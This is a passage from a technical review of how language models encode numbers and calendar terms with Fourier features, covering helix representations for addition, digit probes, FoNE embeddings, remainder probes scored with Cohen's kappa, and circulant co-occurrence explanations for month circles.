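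In ordinary addition, larger numbers tend to have larger sums, so counting how often each number occurs with each answer is enough to put the numbers in order. In modular addition over all pairs, every number occurs with every answer equally often, so these counts are the same for every number. The embeddings can therefore get their structure only from statistics that involve both numbers in a pair, and over all pairs these statistics favour no frequency over any other.

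## Which Fourier frequencies appear in the number embeddings of models trained on text?

Models trained on text mostly learn the same Fourier frequencies, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, presumably because nearly all the numbers in their training data are in base 10. The frequencies vary more between runs in networks trained on modular addition.

The first systematic evidence came from GPT-2 XL, which has a single token for every number from 0 to 520. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu, Sharan and Jia computed the Fourier transform of these 521 embeddings. Periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 had much more power than their neighbours. The number embeddings of other pre-trained models had similar peaks.

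These periods are 10 divided by 5, 4, 2 and 1. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it must be a constant plus a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. We would therefore expect these peaks if the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit have something in common. Fu and colleagues found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in LSTMs (an older, recurrent kind of language model) and even in the token counts of numbers.

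In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They applied principal component analysis to the number embeddings and ranked the frequencies by strength. The same 63 frequencies ranked highest in every model, while random sets of other tokens showed no such agreement.

At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception because its embeddings barely show the wave pattern. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe based on sine waves to identify a number from its embedding, and tested it on numbers left out of its training. The probe was nearly perfect for most models but did poorly on OLMo 2 32B. That model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can add well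 without clean waves in its embedding table.

In a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the probe decoded four numbers incorrectly: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the pattern, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment is small, but unlike most of the others, it changed the embedding table itself.

### A rough size and a last digit

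To find out how GPT-2 XL uses its waves, Zhou, Fu, Sharan and Jia further trained (fine-tuned) it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. They then multiplied the output of each attention layer and each MLP by the unembedding to see how much it raised or lowered the score of each possible answer.

Some MLP and attention outputs raised the scores of all answers of about the right size, while others raised the scores of answers with the right remainder. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

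Together, these two kinds of information determine the sum. The last digits, 5 and 3, add up to 8, so the sum must end in 8. If the rough estimate is 105, the closest number ending in 8 is 108. Any whole-number estimate from 104 to 112 gives the same answer, but an estimate of 102 would give 98, which is wrong by exactly 10.

The same thing happens with waves. Suppose three cosine waves, with periods 2, 5 and 10, all peak at 108. Their sum is 3 there and at most 0.5 at every other whole number from 99 to 117. But the sum is also 3 at 98 and 118, because 10 is a multiple of all three periods. Distinguishing 108 from these two numbers requires waves with much longer periods, which don't have to peak exactly at 108.

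To test this account, the researchers filtered each layer's output, changing it as little as possible while removing its effect on the scores at either low or high frequencies. The dividing line was 50 cycles over the list, a period of 10.4, so the wave with period 10 counts as high-frequency. The table shows the accuracy of the filtered models. The unfiltered model's accuracy was 99.74%.

| Frequencies removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
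|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| High | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs mainly supply the rough size of the answer, and attention mainly supplies the remainder. The division isn't strict, because removing the high frequencies from both does far more damage than removing them from attention alone. The errors fit this division. Removing low frequencies from the MLPs led to errors such as 10, 50 or 100, while every error was smaller than 6 when high frequencies were removed from attention.

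Models without fine-tuning make similar mistakes. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 93% of wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all of them were. These errors are weaker evidence for waves, since any method that handles digits separately could produce them.

### What pre-training contributes

The same study compared pre-trained models with models that started from random weights and saw only addition problems:

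| Model | Starting point | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Pre-trained | 99.74% |
| GPT-2 XL | Random weights | 94.44% |
| GPT-2 small | Random weights | 53.95% |
| GPT-2 small | Random weights, but with pre-trained embeddings held fixed | 100% |

The GPT-2 XL that started from random weights had no high-frequency peaks in its embeddings. All its answers were within 2 of the correct one, so it had learned the rough size but not a reliable last digit. A network can't rely on rough size in this way for modular addition, because 112 and 0 are adjacent modulo 113.

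The result for GPT-2 small held across five runs. It shows that something in the pre-trained embedding table makes addition much easier to learn. It doesn't show that the peaks are responsible, because the table also contains low-frequency information about the size of numbers, along with whatever else the model learned about numbers from text. A stricter test would remove only the peaks from the fixed embeddings and retrain the rest of the model.

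### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how the larger models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. They examined the residual stream rather than the embedding table. After GPT-J's first layer, the Fourier spectrum of its number vectors had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the vectors' first principal component was nearly linear in the number.

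A circle combined with a line gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore fitted each number's vector with

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where C is a matrix that gives each of the nine functions in the brackets its own direction. The result is four circles that share one line. Most of the fitted directions were close to right angles with each other. The period of 100 was partly an assumption, which the researchers chose because it was strong in the spectrum and suits a base-10 system.

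The peak at period 2 appeared in the spectrum of 360 numbers but not of 361. The Fourier transform of a list with an odd length includes no wave with a period of exactly 2. Even a perfect alternation between odd and even numbers would put only 41% of its power at each of the two nearest frequencies and spread the rest over others. The GPT-2 XL study used a list of 521 numbers but avoided this problem by using waves that complete whole cycles over 520.

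Kantamneni and Tegmark used interventions to test whether the models rely on the helix. For example, they could run GPT-J on 40 + 7, replace the vector for 40 with the fitted helix vector for 23, and measure how much the score of 30 rises. They averaged this rise over 100 pairs of sums and took the best layer for each kind of replacement:

| Replacement for the number's vector | Rise in the score |
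|---|---|
| The full original vector | 8.34 |
| Helix (four circles and a line) | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix did better than nine principal components, even though no other nine directions capture more of the vectors' spread. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not have this effect. Removing the helix's directions from the vectors hurt addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

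On three other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did better than the helix. The vectors must contain useful information about numbers that the helix leaves out. The interventions also worked much better after the first layer than directly on the embeddings, so that layer at least partly creates the helix that GPT-J uses.

The line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly 10 in 74% of cases. Sums that needed a carry were no more common when the answer was 10 too low, so forgotten carries don't seem to be the cause.

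In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores. The researchers call this the clock algorithm, though they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

This seems to conflict with the filtering results for GPT-2 XL, where attention supplied most of the remainders. But filtering only shows which layers' outputs contain a frequency, and earlier layers may have computed it. In GPT-J, five of the 20 most important attention heads, nearly all in late layers, take a finished sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. Attention in GPT-2 XL could be doing the same, though neither study tested this.

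### Digits or waves?

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the same kind of vectors without mentioning a helix. For each digit of a number, they trained a linear probe that maps the number's vector to one of ten positions on a circle. From layer 3 onward, the probes identified all the digits of an unseen number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases were typically no more than 20% accurate, except in base 5, where they did fairly well. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each possible number, identified the number less than 1% of the time.

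The two descriptions are identical for the last digit, since a circle with ten positions repeats every 10 numbers, just as a wave with period 10 does, but they differ for the tens digit. If a model had a separate circle for tens, all the numbers from 40 to 49 would sit at one point, and 50 would be 36 degrees further on. On the helix, the position on the circle with period 100 moves 3.6 degrees each time the number increases by 1.

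This difference is small in practice. In a Fourier transform of the stepped tens circle, 97% of the power is in the wave with period 100. A linear probe trained on a smooth wave of period 100 would place every number within 16.2 degrees of its tens digit's position. The boundary between digits is 18 degrees from that position, so without noise the probe would get every tens digit right. Levy and Geva's accuracies are therefore consistent with both smooth waves and separate digits.

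The two accounts are best seen as describing largely the same structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves call decimal digits a generalised helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) gives a more direct example: a model whose vectors for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Waves with periods 5 and 2 together produce this shape.

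The accounts still differ on what else a number's vector contains. The helix account includes a line for overall size and separate circles for periods 2 and 5, which the digit account does not require. In a relevant test, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375+0=" and reversed a number's vector along the two directions of one digit's probe. This should add 5 to that digit modulo 10, so an intervention on the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a close answer in about half. Changing the number along a linear direction instead gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

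The helix may be one reason the exact results were rare. Reversing the period-10 circle should turn 375 into 370, but the period-2 circle would still indicate an odd number, and the line would still indicate 375. Levy and Geva similarly suggest that the model has secondary representations or that some information has already moved on before layer 3. They don't claim that digits are the model's only representation of a number.

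Measurements around numbers such as 49 and 50 could show whether the tens circle turns smoothly or in steps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) already gives some evidence of waves that the last digit, which repeats every 10 numbers, can't produce. Its probes of a Llama model's vectors for sums detected a period of 20 as well as 2, 5 and 10.

### Building the waves in

If waves help with arithmetic, a designer could build them into the number embeddings rather than leave the model to learn them. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Fourier Number Embedding. All four researchers from the GPT-2 XL study wrote the paper with Mahdi Soltanolkotabi.

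FoNE represents every number as a single token, whatever its length. The embedding adds a learned vector, shared by all numbers, to a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For 18, the cosine and sine are (0.31, −0.95) for period 10 and (0.43, 0.90) for period 100. At the output, the model uses a pair of entries for each digit and picks the nearest of ten positions on a circle. FoNE combines both descriptions, with smooth waves at the input and separate digits at the output.

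Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with different ways of writing numbers:

| Number format | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Ordinary tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |

For six-digit decimal addition, FoNE reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, while the standard formats needed 409,600. FoNE also had the best multiplication results of the formats tested, although *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues that sine-wave codes make addition simple but are poorly suited to multiplication.

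Adding circles with periods 2 and 5 made almost no difference to FoNE's accuracy. With only period-5 circles, accuracy fell below 5%, because a period-5 circle can't distinguish 2 from 7. So a network with exact inputs doesn't need the peaks at periods 2 and 5 that language models learn. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these peaks make learned embeddings more robust, and the geometry supports this. If every digit's vector has length 1, the closest two digits are 0.62 apart on a period-10 circle alone, but 1.29 apart when the vector combines equally large circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The wider spacing makes noise less likely to turn one digit into another.

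FoNE also helped with ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues trained 117-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens of web text and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On the words in passages that contain numbers, perplexity was 67.4 with ordinary tokens, 46.9 with FoNE, and 49.2 with xVal, an earlier method that multiplies one learned vector by the number's value and uses no waves. Most of FoNE's improvement therefore seems to come from giving each number a single token.

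These gains show that transformers can use waves with base-10 periods, and that exact waves make arithmetic easier to learn. But a model may use the waves it learns for itself differently. Unlike a learned embedding table, FoNE has waves without noise, covers numbers that have no token of their own in an ordinary vocabulary, and comes with an output layer that scores each digit separately.

In the most relevant comparison, Zhou and colleagues took a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and learned number embeddings, and trained it on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical text, with and without a simplified form of FoNE added to its existing tokens. Accuracy on four-digit addition was 59.0% with FoNE and 51.4% without it, so the more precise waves corrected some of the model's mistakes. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were almost the same.

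## Does a Fourier peak mean that an embedding encodes a number's remainder?

A Fourier peak doesn't necessarily mean that an embedding encodes a number's remainder. A peak at period 10 shows that the average embedding of numbers depends on their last digit. It doesn't show that the last digit of one number, such as 437, can be read from its embedding. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues tested for both properties and found that some models have the first without the second.

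Every system examined had Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and two older sets of word vectors, GloVe and FastText. They did not include OLMo 2 32B, a known exception.

### Peaks from token counts

The same peaks appear without any model, in the raw counts of each number from 0 to 999 in the training text. Fu and colleagues computed the spectrum of these counts by treating each count as an embedding with a single entry.

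The likely cause is that people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more common than other numbers of similar size. One reason they give is that a round number can stand for a range of values, so a speaker can say "100" for 103.

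Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, measured this preference for the numbers 1 to 99 in books in six languages. After controlling for the number's size, divisibility by 10 had the largest effect on the logarithm of a number's count in English, with a coefficient of 1.13. The coefficient was 0.40 for divisibility by 5, 0.13 for 3 and 0.12 for 2, and the other languages gave similar results. A preference for multiples of 10 is enough to produce all three peaks, because a column with a 1 at every multiple of 10 and zeros elsewhere has equal power at all three periods.

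Token counts enter the embeddings through the model's output. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, derive the approximation

log(average probability of token w) ≈ e_w · h − constant

where e_w is the token's output vector and h is the average of the model's final vectors. To make a token common overall, training therefore moves its vector along h. In GPT-2 small, a weighted sum of the vector's entries explained 89% of the variance in this log probability. The models that Cho and colleagues followed through training picked up token counts very early.

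GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so its token embeddings contain the counts too. The models that Fu and colleagues trained also have tied tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows that the output can strongly influence a tied table. In a model with 1 billion parameters, after 10,000 training steps, the lengths of the tied vectors varied with token count in much the same way as those of a separate output table, while a separate input table had hardly changed from its random start.

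To test whether counts alone can produce the peaks, Fu and colleagues replaced every number token in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. Common numbers stayed common, but the surrounding text could no longer be used to predict which number would appear. A transformer trained on this text had almost the same peaks as one trained on the original.

### Scoring a probe with Cohen's kappa

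To find out whether embeddings encode remainders, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict n mod T, the remainder of n after division by T, from the embedding of n. They tested each probe on numbers left out of its training. Raw accuracy is hard to compare across values of T, because guessing is right half the time for T = 2 but only a tenth of the time for T = 10. They therefore used Cohen's kappa:

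κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The scores below are κ multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 100. An accuracy of 86.9% gives a score of 85.4 for last digits but would give only 74 for odd and even numbers.

The main comparison used models of roughly 300 million parameters, all trained on the same text. The transformer scored 96 at T = 2 and 85 at T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. The LSTM and the raw token counts scored at chance for every T, even though the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer.

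A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. The transformer scored only 63.5 at T = 5, but dividing the last digit predicted by the T = 10 probe by 5 and keeping the remainder would give a κ of at least 83.6. The T = 5 score is lower because a single linear probe has to group 2 with 7 and 3 with 8, and those digits may lie far apart. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a linear probe was only 51.1% accurate on a property that was the product of two linearly readable ones.

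### Why a large peak may not help

Call the numbers that share a remainder a class. If we average the embeddings in each class, every wave that repeats after T numbers survives, and all the other waves cancel out. Let Φ be the total power of the surviving waves, leaving out the constant one. For a list of N numbers, with N a multiple of T, Fu and colleagues prove that

scatter between classes = Φ / N
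scatter within classes = (power at all other nonzero frequencies) / N

The first scatter is the mean squared distance from the class averages to the overall average. The second is the mean squared distance from each embedding to its own class average.

Their main theorem shows that a linear probe can beat chance only if there is power at these frequencies. This power isn't sufficient, though, because Φ can be arbitrarily large while the best linear probe stays arbitrarily close to chance.

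The proof of the second part uses embeddings with only one entry:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

Here r is the remainder of n after division by T, and m is the number of whole times T goes into n. For T = 2 and the numbers 0 to 7, r alternates between 0 and 1 while m runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Setting A = 1 and B = 0.1 gives

0, 1, 0.1, 1.1, 0.2, 1.2, 0.3, 1.3

All the even numbers have embeddings of 0.3 or less and all the odd numbers 1 or more, so one cut-off separates them. With B = 1.5, the embeddings are

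0, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5, 5.5

Even and odd numbers now alternate along the line. A linear probe with two classes can make only one cut, and the best it can do is to put the cut just above 0, which classifies five of the eight numbers correctly. The table compares the power spectra, with B = 2 added:

| B | Power at period 8 | Period 4 | Period 2.7 | Period 2 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
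| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 7.68 | 2.25 | 1.32 | 2 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 13.66 | 4 | 2.34 | 2 | 62.5% |

Changing B doesn't affect the power at period 2, because it moves both class averages by the same amount. Raising B only spreads out the numbers within each class. The scatter between classes stays at 0.25, while the scatter within them rises from 0.0125 at B = 0.1 to 2.8 at B = 1.5. Longer lists bring the best accuracy closer to chance. For 1,000 numbers and ten remainders, the best accuracy is at most 10.9% once B is more than nine times A.

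At B = 2, the embeddings are the numbers 0 to 7. They have as much power at period 2 as the other two lists, but no peak there, because the neighbouring frequency has more power. So the theorem is about power, and a visible peak isn't necessary either. If one column contained only a small alternating entry, a probe could use it to separate odd from even perfectly, even if larger waves in other columns hid its peak.

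The first part of the theorem also needs a small correction. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. Even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2, yet a cut at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. A linear probe still needs power at that period to classify every number correctly. Without that power, logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used for their probes, would learn nothing from the full list.

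The construction works because remainder and size share a single dimension. If r and m each had their own axis, a probe could ignore m and read the remainder perfectly for any B. A power spectrum sums power over all dimensions, so it measures the total scatter between and within classes but doesn't show whether the two kinds of scatter lie along the same directions.

In a real embedding table, the best direction for a probe is the one with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter. At T = 10, this ratio was about a hundredth as large for the LSTM as for the transformer. The LSTM's within-class scatter also had 8,569 times as much variance in its widest direction as in its narrowest. Fu and colleagues conclude that this variation obscures the periodic signal. They note that the LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the token counts, which would explain the result. A number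 may be common because it is round or because it is small, so its count is a poor guide to its last digit.

### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues then changed the training text, or how much of it the model could see at once, to find out where readable remainders come from. They kept the transformer and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight updates) the same. Besides resampling the numbers, they tried three kinds of change:

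- They swapped numbers between texts. Each document kept its words, but its numbers came from a run of consecutive numbers elsewhere in the collection.
- They cut the text into short windows and prevented the model from looking beyond the current one.
- They isolated numbers from each other, by dividing the text into segments with at most one, two or eight numbers and blocking attention between segments.

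| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Number tokens resampled | chance |

The Fourier peaks hardly changed in any of these conditions. The remainders became harder to read as the model lost information about which words and numbers appear together. Swapping, which preserves the natural order of numbers but separates them from their text, made the remainders harder to read than isolating each number with its text did. Neither the order of numbers nor their text was enough on its own to match the original score.

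The effects of isolating a number and shortening its context are hard to separate. A segment with only one number is usually much shorter than the original context of 1,024 tokens, so part of the drop to 45.0 may come from the loss of surrounding text rather than the loss of the other numbers.

Resampling shows that counts alone can produce peaks, but not that they are the only source of the peaks in an ordinary transformer. A probe can read remainders only if the average embeddings differ between remainder classes, and these differences add Fourier power at the same periods. In the transformer trained on the original text, Fourier power and the probe's accuracy rose smoothly together, without the sudden change seen in grokking.

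Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The one trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on resampled numbers, even though the two had similar peaks. But the models differed in all their layers, not just their embeddings, so this result can't show that the readable remainders caused the faster learning.

### Architecture and optimizer

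Depth doesn't seem to cause the LSTM's failure, since versions with 4 and 12 layers both stayed at chance. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, raised the 12-layer model's κ to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. They also reduced the ratio of its largest to smallest within-class variance from 8,569 to 1,048. It is still unclear why residual connections help.

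Two methods that use only co-occurrence fell in between. On the same text, word2vec scored 29.3 at T = 10. PPMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, scored 27.1. Even the transformer that was given one number at a time did better than both.

The optimizer mattered less than the architecture. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, the standard choice, with Muon, a newer method for updating weight matrices:

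| Model | κ at T = 10 with Muon | With AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

In the Muon runs, AdamW updated the embedding table, so Muon must have affected the embeddings indirectly, through the rest of the network. The LSTM used AdamW throughout, so the fairest comparison for it is the AdamW transformer's 72.1, which is still far above chance.

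### Models that learn only to add

Models can learn remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights only on addition, and the result depended on whether each number fitted into a single token.

In one task the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. For example, the model sees 48,700 + 25,600 as 48 and 700 plus 25 and 600. The last two tokens add up to 1,300, so the last token of the answer has to be 300, with 1 carried to the next group. In general, for groups aᵢ and bᵢ,

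cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1000

so every token of the answer requires a remainder. With either optimizer, the embeddings developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect scores at T = 2, 5 and 10. A stricter probe, which had to place each number near one of ten positions on a circle, identified the last digit of 84% of unseen numbers.

In the other task, all numbers and sums were at most 999, and each had its own token. These sums never wrap around, so the training data are the same whether the arithmetic is ordinary, modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111. Models trained with Muon had peaks at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10, and their remainder scores were near chance. With AdamW, one run grokked and another never generalised. The circular probe was 11% accurate. These results fit the earlier finding that GPT-2 XL has no high-frequency peaks when it learns only single-token addition.

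The two tasks also differ in the size of their numbers, but Fu and colleagues removed this difference in a further experiment by training models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Peaks and readable remainders at 2, 5 and 10 appeared with the tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits, but neither appeared with the one that gave most numbers a single token.

It is less clear why the model favours periods of 2, 5 and 10 when the task requires remainders modulo 1,000. Fu and colleagues argue that the task pushes the tied embedding table towards more power at waves that repeat every 1,000 numbers, and so at every period that divides 1,000. But this doesn't single out any period, because every wave in the Fourier transform of a list of 1,000 numbers repeats after 1,000.

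Fu and colleagues' experiments with other number bases are more informative. Training on six-digit addition gave perfect probes at T = 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and at T = 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 2 is the only prime factor of 16.

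This explanation is plausible, but three bases are a small sample, and tests in bases 9 and 12 would help. The chance-level scores in base 16 also don't show that the model lacked useful waves. The prime 113 can't be split either, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 still used circles with arbitrary frequencies, which probes for small remainders could miss.

### Which earlier findings still hold

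These results weaken any argument that infers learned modular arithmetic directly from a peak in the embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* calls such inferences unreliable, including those in the earlier *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, whose four authors all worked on both papers. The agreement that Štefánik and colleagues found between the strongest frequencies of eight models is also less surprising, because similar token counts in the models' training texts could produce much of it.

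The filtering experiments on GPT-2 XL still show that the model used high frequencies, whatever the origin of the peaks in its embeddings. An embedding table trained on resampled numbers would be a useful control for the test with frozen pre-trained embeddings, because it has the peaks but no readable remainders.

Fu and colleagues list the modular addition study by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred modular structure from spectra, but Nanda and colleagues presented the sparse spectrum only as suggestive evidence and relied mainly on other tests. Token counts can't explain the peaks they found, because every number occurs equally often in the full addition table. The later parts of their network made no significant use of one of the strong frequencies in its embeddings, so a peak doesn't always mean that the network uses that frequency.

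Other evidence does not depend on Fourier peaks. Kadlčík and colleagues used probes to recover the exact values of unseen numbers from most models' embeddings, and Štefánik and colleagues later decoded numbers in ordinary sentences throughout the layers of six models. Such probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* provides evidence of use by applying probes trained on addition to change a Llama model's answers about months, weekdays and hours.

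The original conclusion about remainders holds for the pre-trained models that started this line of research. Fu and colleagues ran their linear probe for remainders after division by T on eight published models, and all scored above 98 at T = 2, 5 and 10. GPT-2 small scored 99.9 at T = 10 but was at chance at T = 3, 7 and 9. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 at T = 3, and DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested, also reached 84.4 at T = 7 and 92.0 at T = 9.

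## Why does ordinary text place months and years on curves made of sine waves?

The embeddings of months and years also contain waves, and their source is better understood than that of the number peaks. Karkada and colleagues derive these waves from a regularity in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December do. The pattern of co-occurrence therefore stays roughly the same when every month shifts by one place.

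### From co-occurrence to vectors

The theory starts with word embedding models such as word2vec. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear near each other. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with a matrix M that has one row and one column for each word:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

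The entry is 0 for unrelated words, 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as they would by chance, and −2 for words that never appear together. It is close to log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) unless it is near its limits of −2 and 2.

The theory builds on an earlier result that training word2vec is approximately the same as finding vectors whose dot products match M. That means minimising the sum of the squared entries of WWᵀ − M, where row i of W is the embedding of word i. An eigenvector of M is a list of numbers, one per word, for which multiplying by M is the same as multiplying every number by a single factor, called the eigenvalue. If W has d columns, an exact solution is to use the d eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues as the columns, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Rotating all the embeddings together gives an equally good solution.

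If the embeddings have enough dimensions, the dot products between the month embeddings equal the 12-by-12 block of M for the months. Those 144 numbers determine the shape the months form, regardless of the rest of the vocabulary.

This step assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia text about half of them are negative. The curves are still made of waves if the positive and negative parts of M each depend only on distance. Karkada and colleagues predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well, but usually not their absolute size.

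### Why a circle of months gives waves

If the months are numbered from 0 to 11 and Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance d between months i and j around the year, we can write Mᵢⱼ as C(d). For example, C(1) applies to December and January as well as to June and July. Each row of the block is then the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry going to the front. A matrix like this is called circulant, and sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of every symmetric circulant matrix, whatever the values of C.

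To see why, multiply the block by a wave with k cycles, vⱼ = cos(2πkj/12). Entry i of the result is

Σ_d C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12)

where d runs from 0 to 11. The rule for the cosine of a sum splits this into two parts:

cos(2πki/12) Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12) − sin(2πki/12) Σ_d C(d) sin(2πkd/12)

The last sum is zero, because the months d places ahead and d places behind have the same C(d) but opposite sines. What remains is the original wave, multiplied by

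λₖ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

The sine wave with k cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same λₖ. So if λₖ is positive, each frequency from 1 to 5 contributes two equally strong columns, a cosine and a sine, which together place the months on a circle. Frequency 6 contributes a single column that alternates between two values. Frequency 0 is constant, so principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the average embedding.

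The eigenvalue λₖ is also P(k), the embeddings' power at frequency k, so the power spectrum of the months is the Fourier transform of the curve C(d).

Months in real text have this symmetry only approximately. In the Wikipedia sample that Storan and colleagues used, replacing each entry of the month block with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart reproduced 87% of the variance between entries. After centring, the four largest eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76. With perfect symmetry, the first would equal the second, and the third would equal the fourth.

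The word "may" occurred 19,115 times in the sample, about six times as often as the other months, mostly as a verb. So Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 occurrences next to digits or another month's name, which raised the average cosine between predicted and measured month positions from 0.90 to 0.96.

### How large is each circle?

The sizes of the circles depend on the shape of C(d). If C(d) were a single cosine, the months would lie on one perfect circle. Karkada and colleagues found that in Wikipedia, C(d) falls off roughly exponentially with distance. This gives it a sharper peak than a cosine, so it also contains higher frequencies.

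They place the year on a scale from −1 to 1, so one unit is six months, and use the curve exp(−|x|/s) for two words a distance x apart. They also add the contributions from neighbouring years, since an April is close to the January before it and not very far from the January after it. For a long list of evenly spaced words, the circle with n cycles then has radius

aₙ = √(2s / (1 + s²π²n²))

Take s = 0.5, which means that the exponential falls to 37% of its starting value after three months. For n = 1 the formula gives √(1/3.47), or 0.54. With only twelve words, the exact radii are slightly larger:

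| Cycles per year | Radius, long list | Radius, twelve months | Share of the months' spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 7% |

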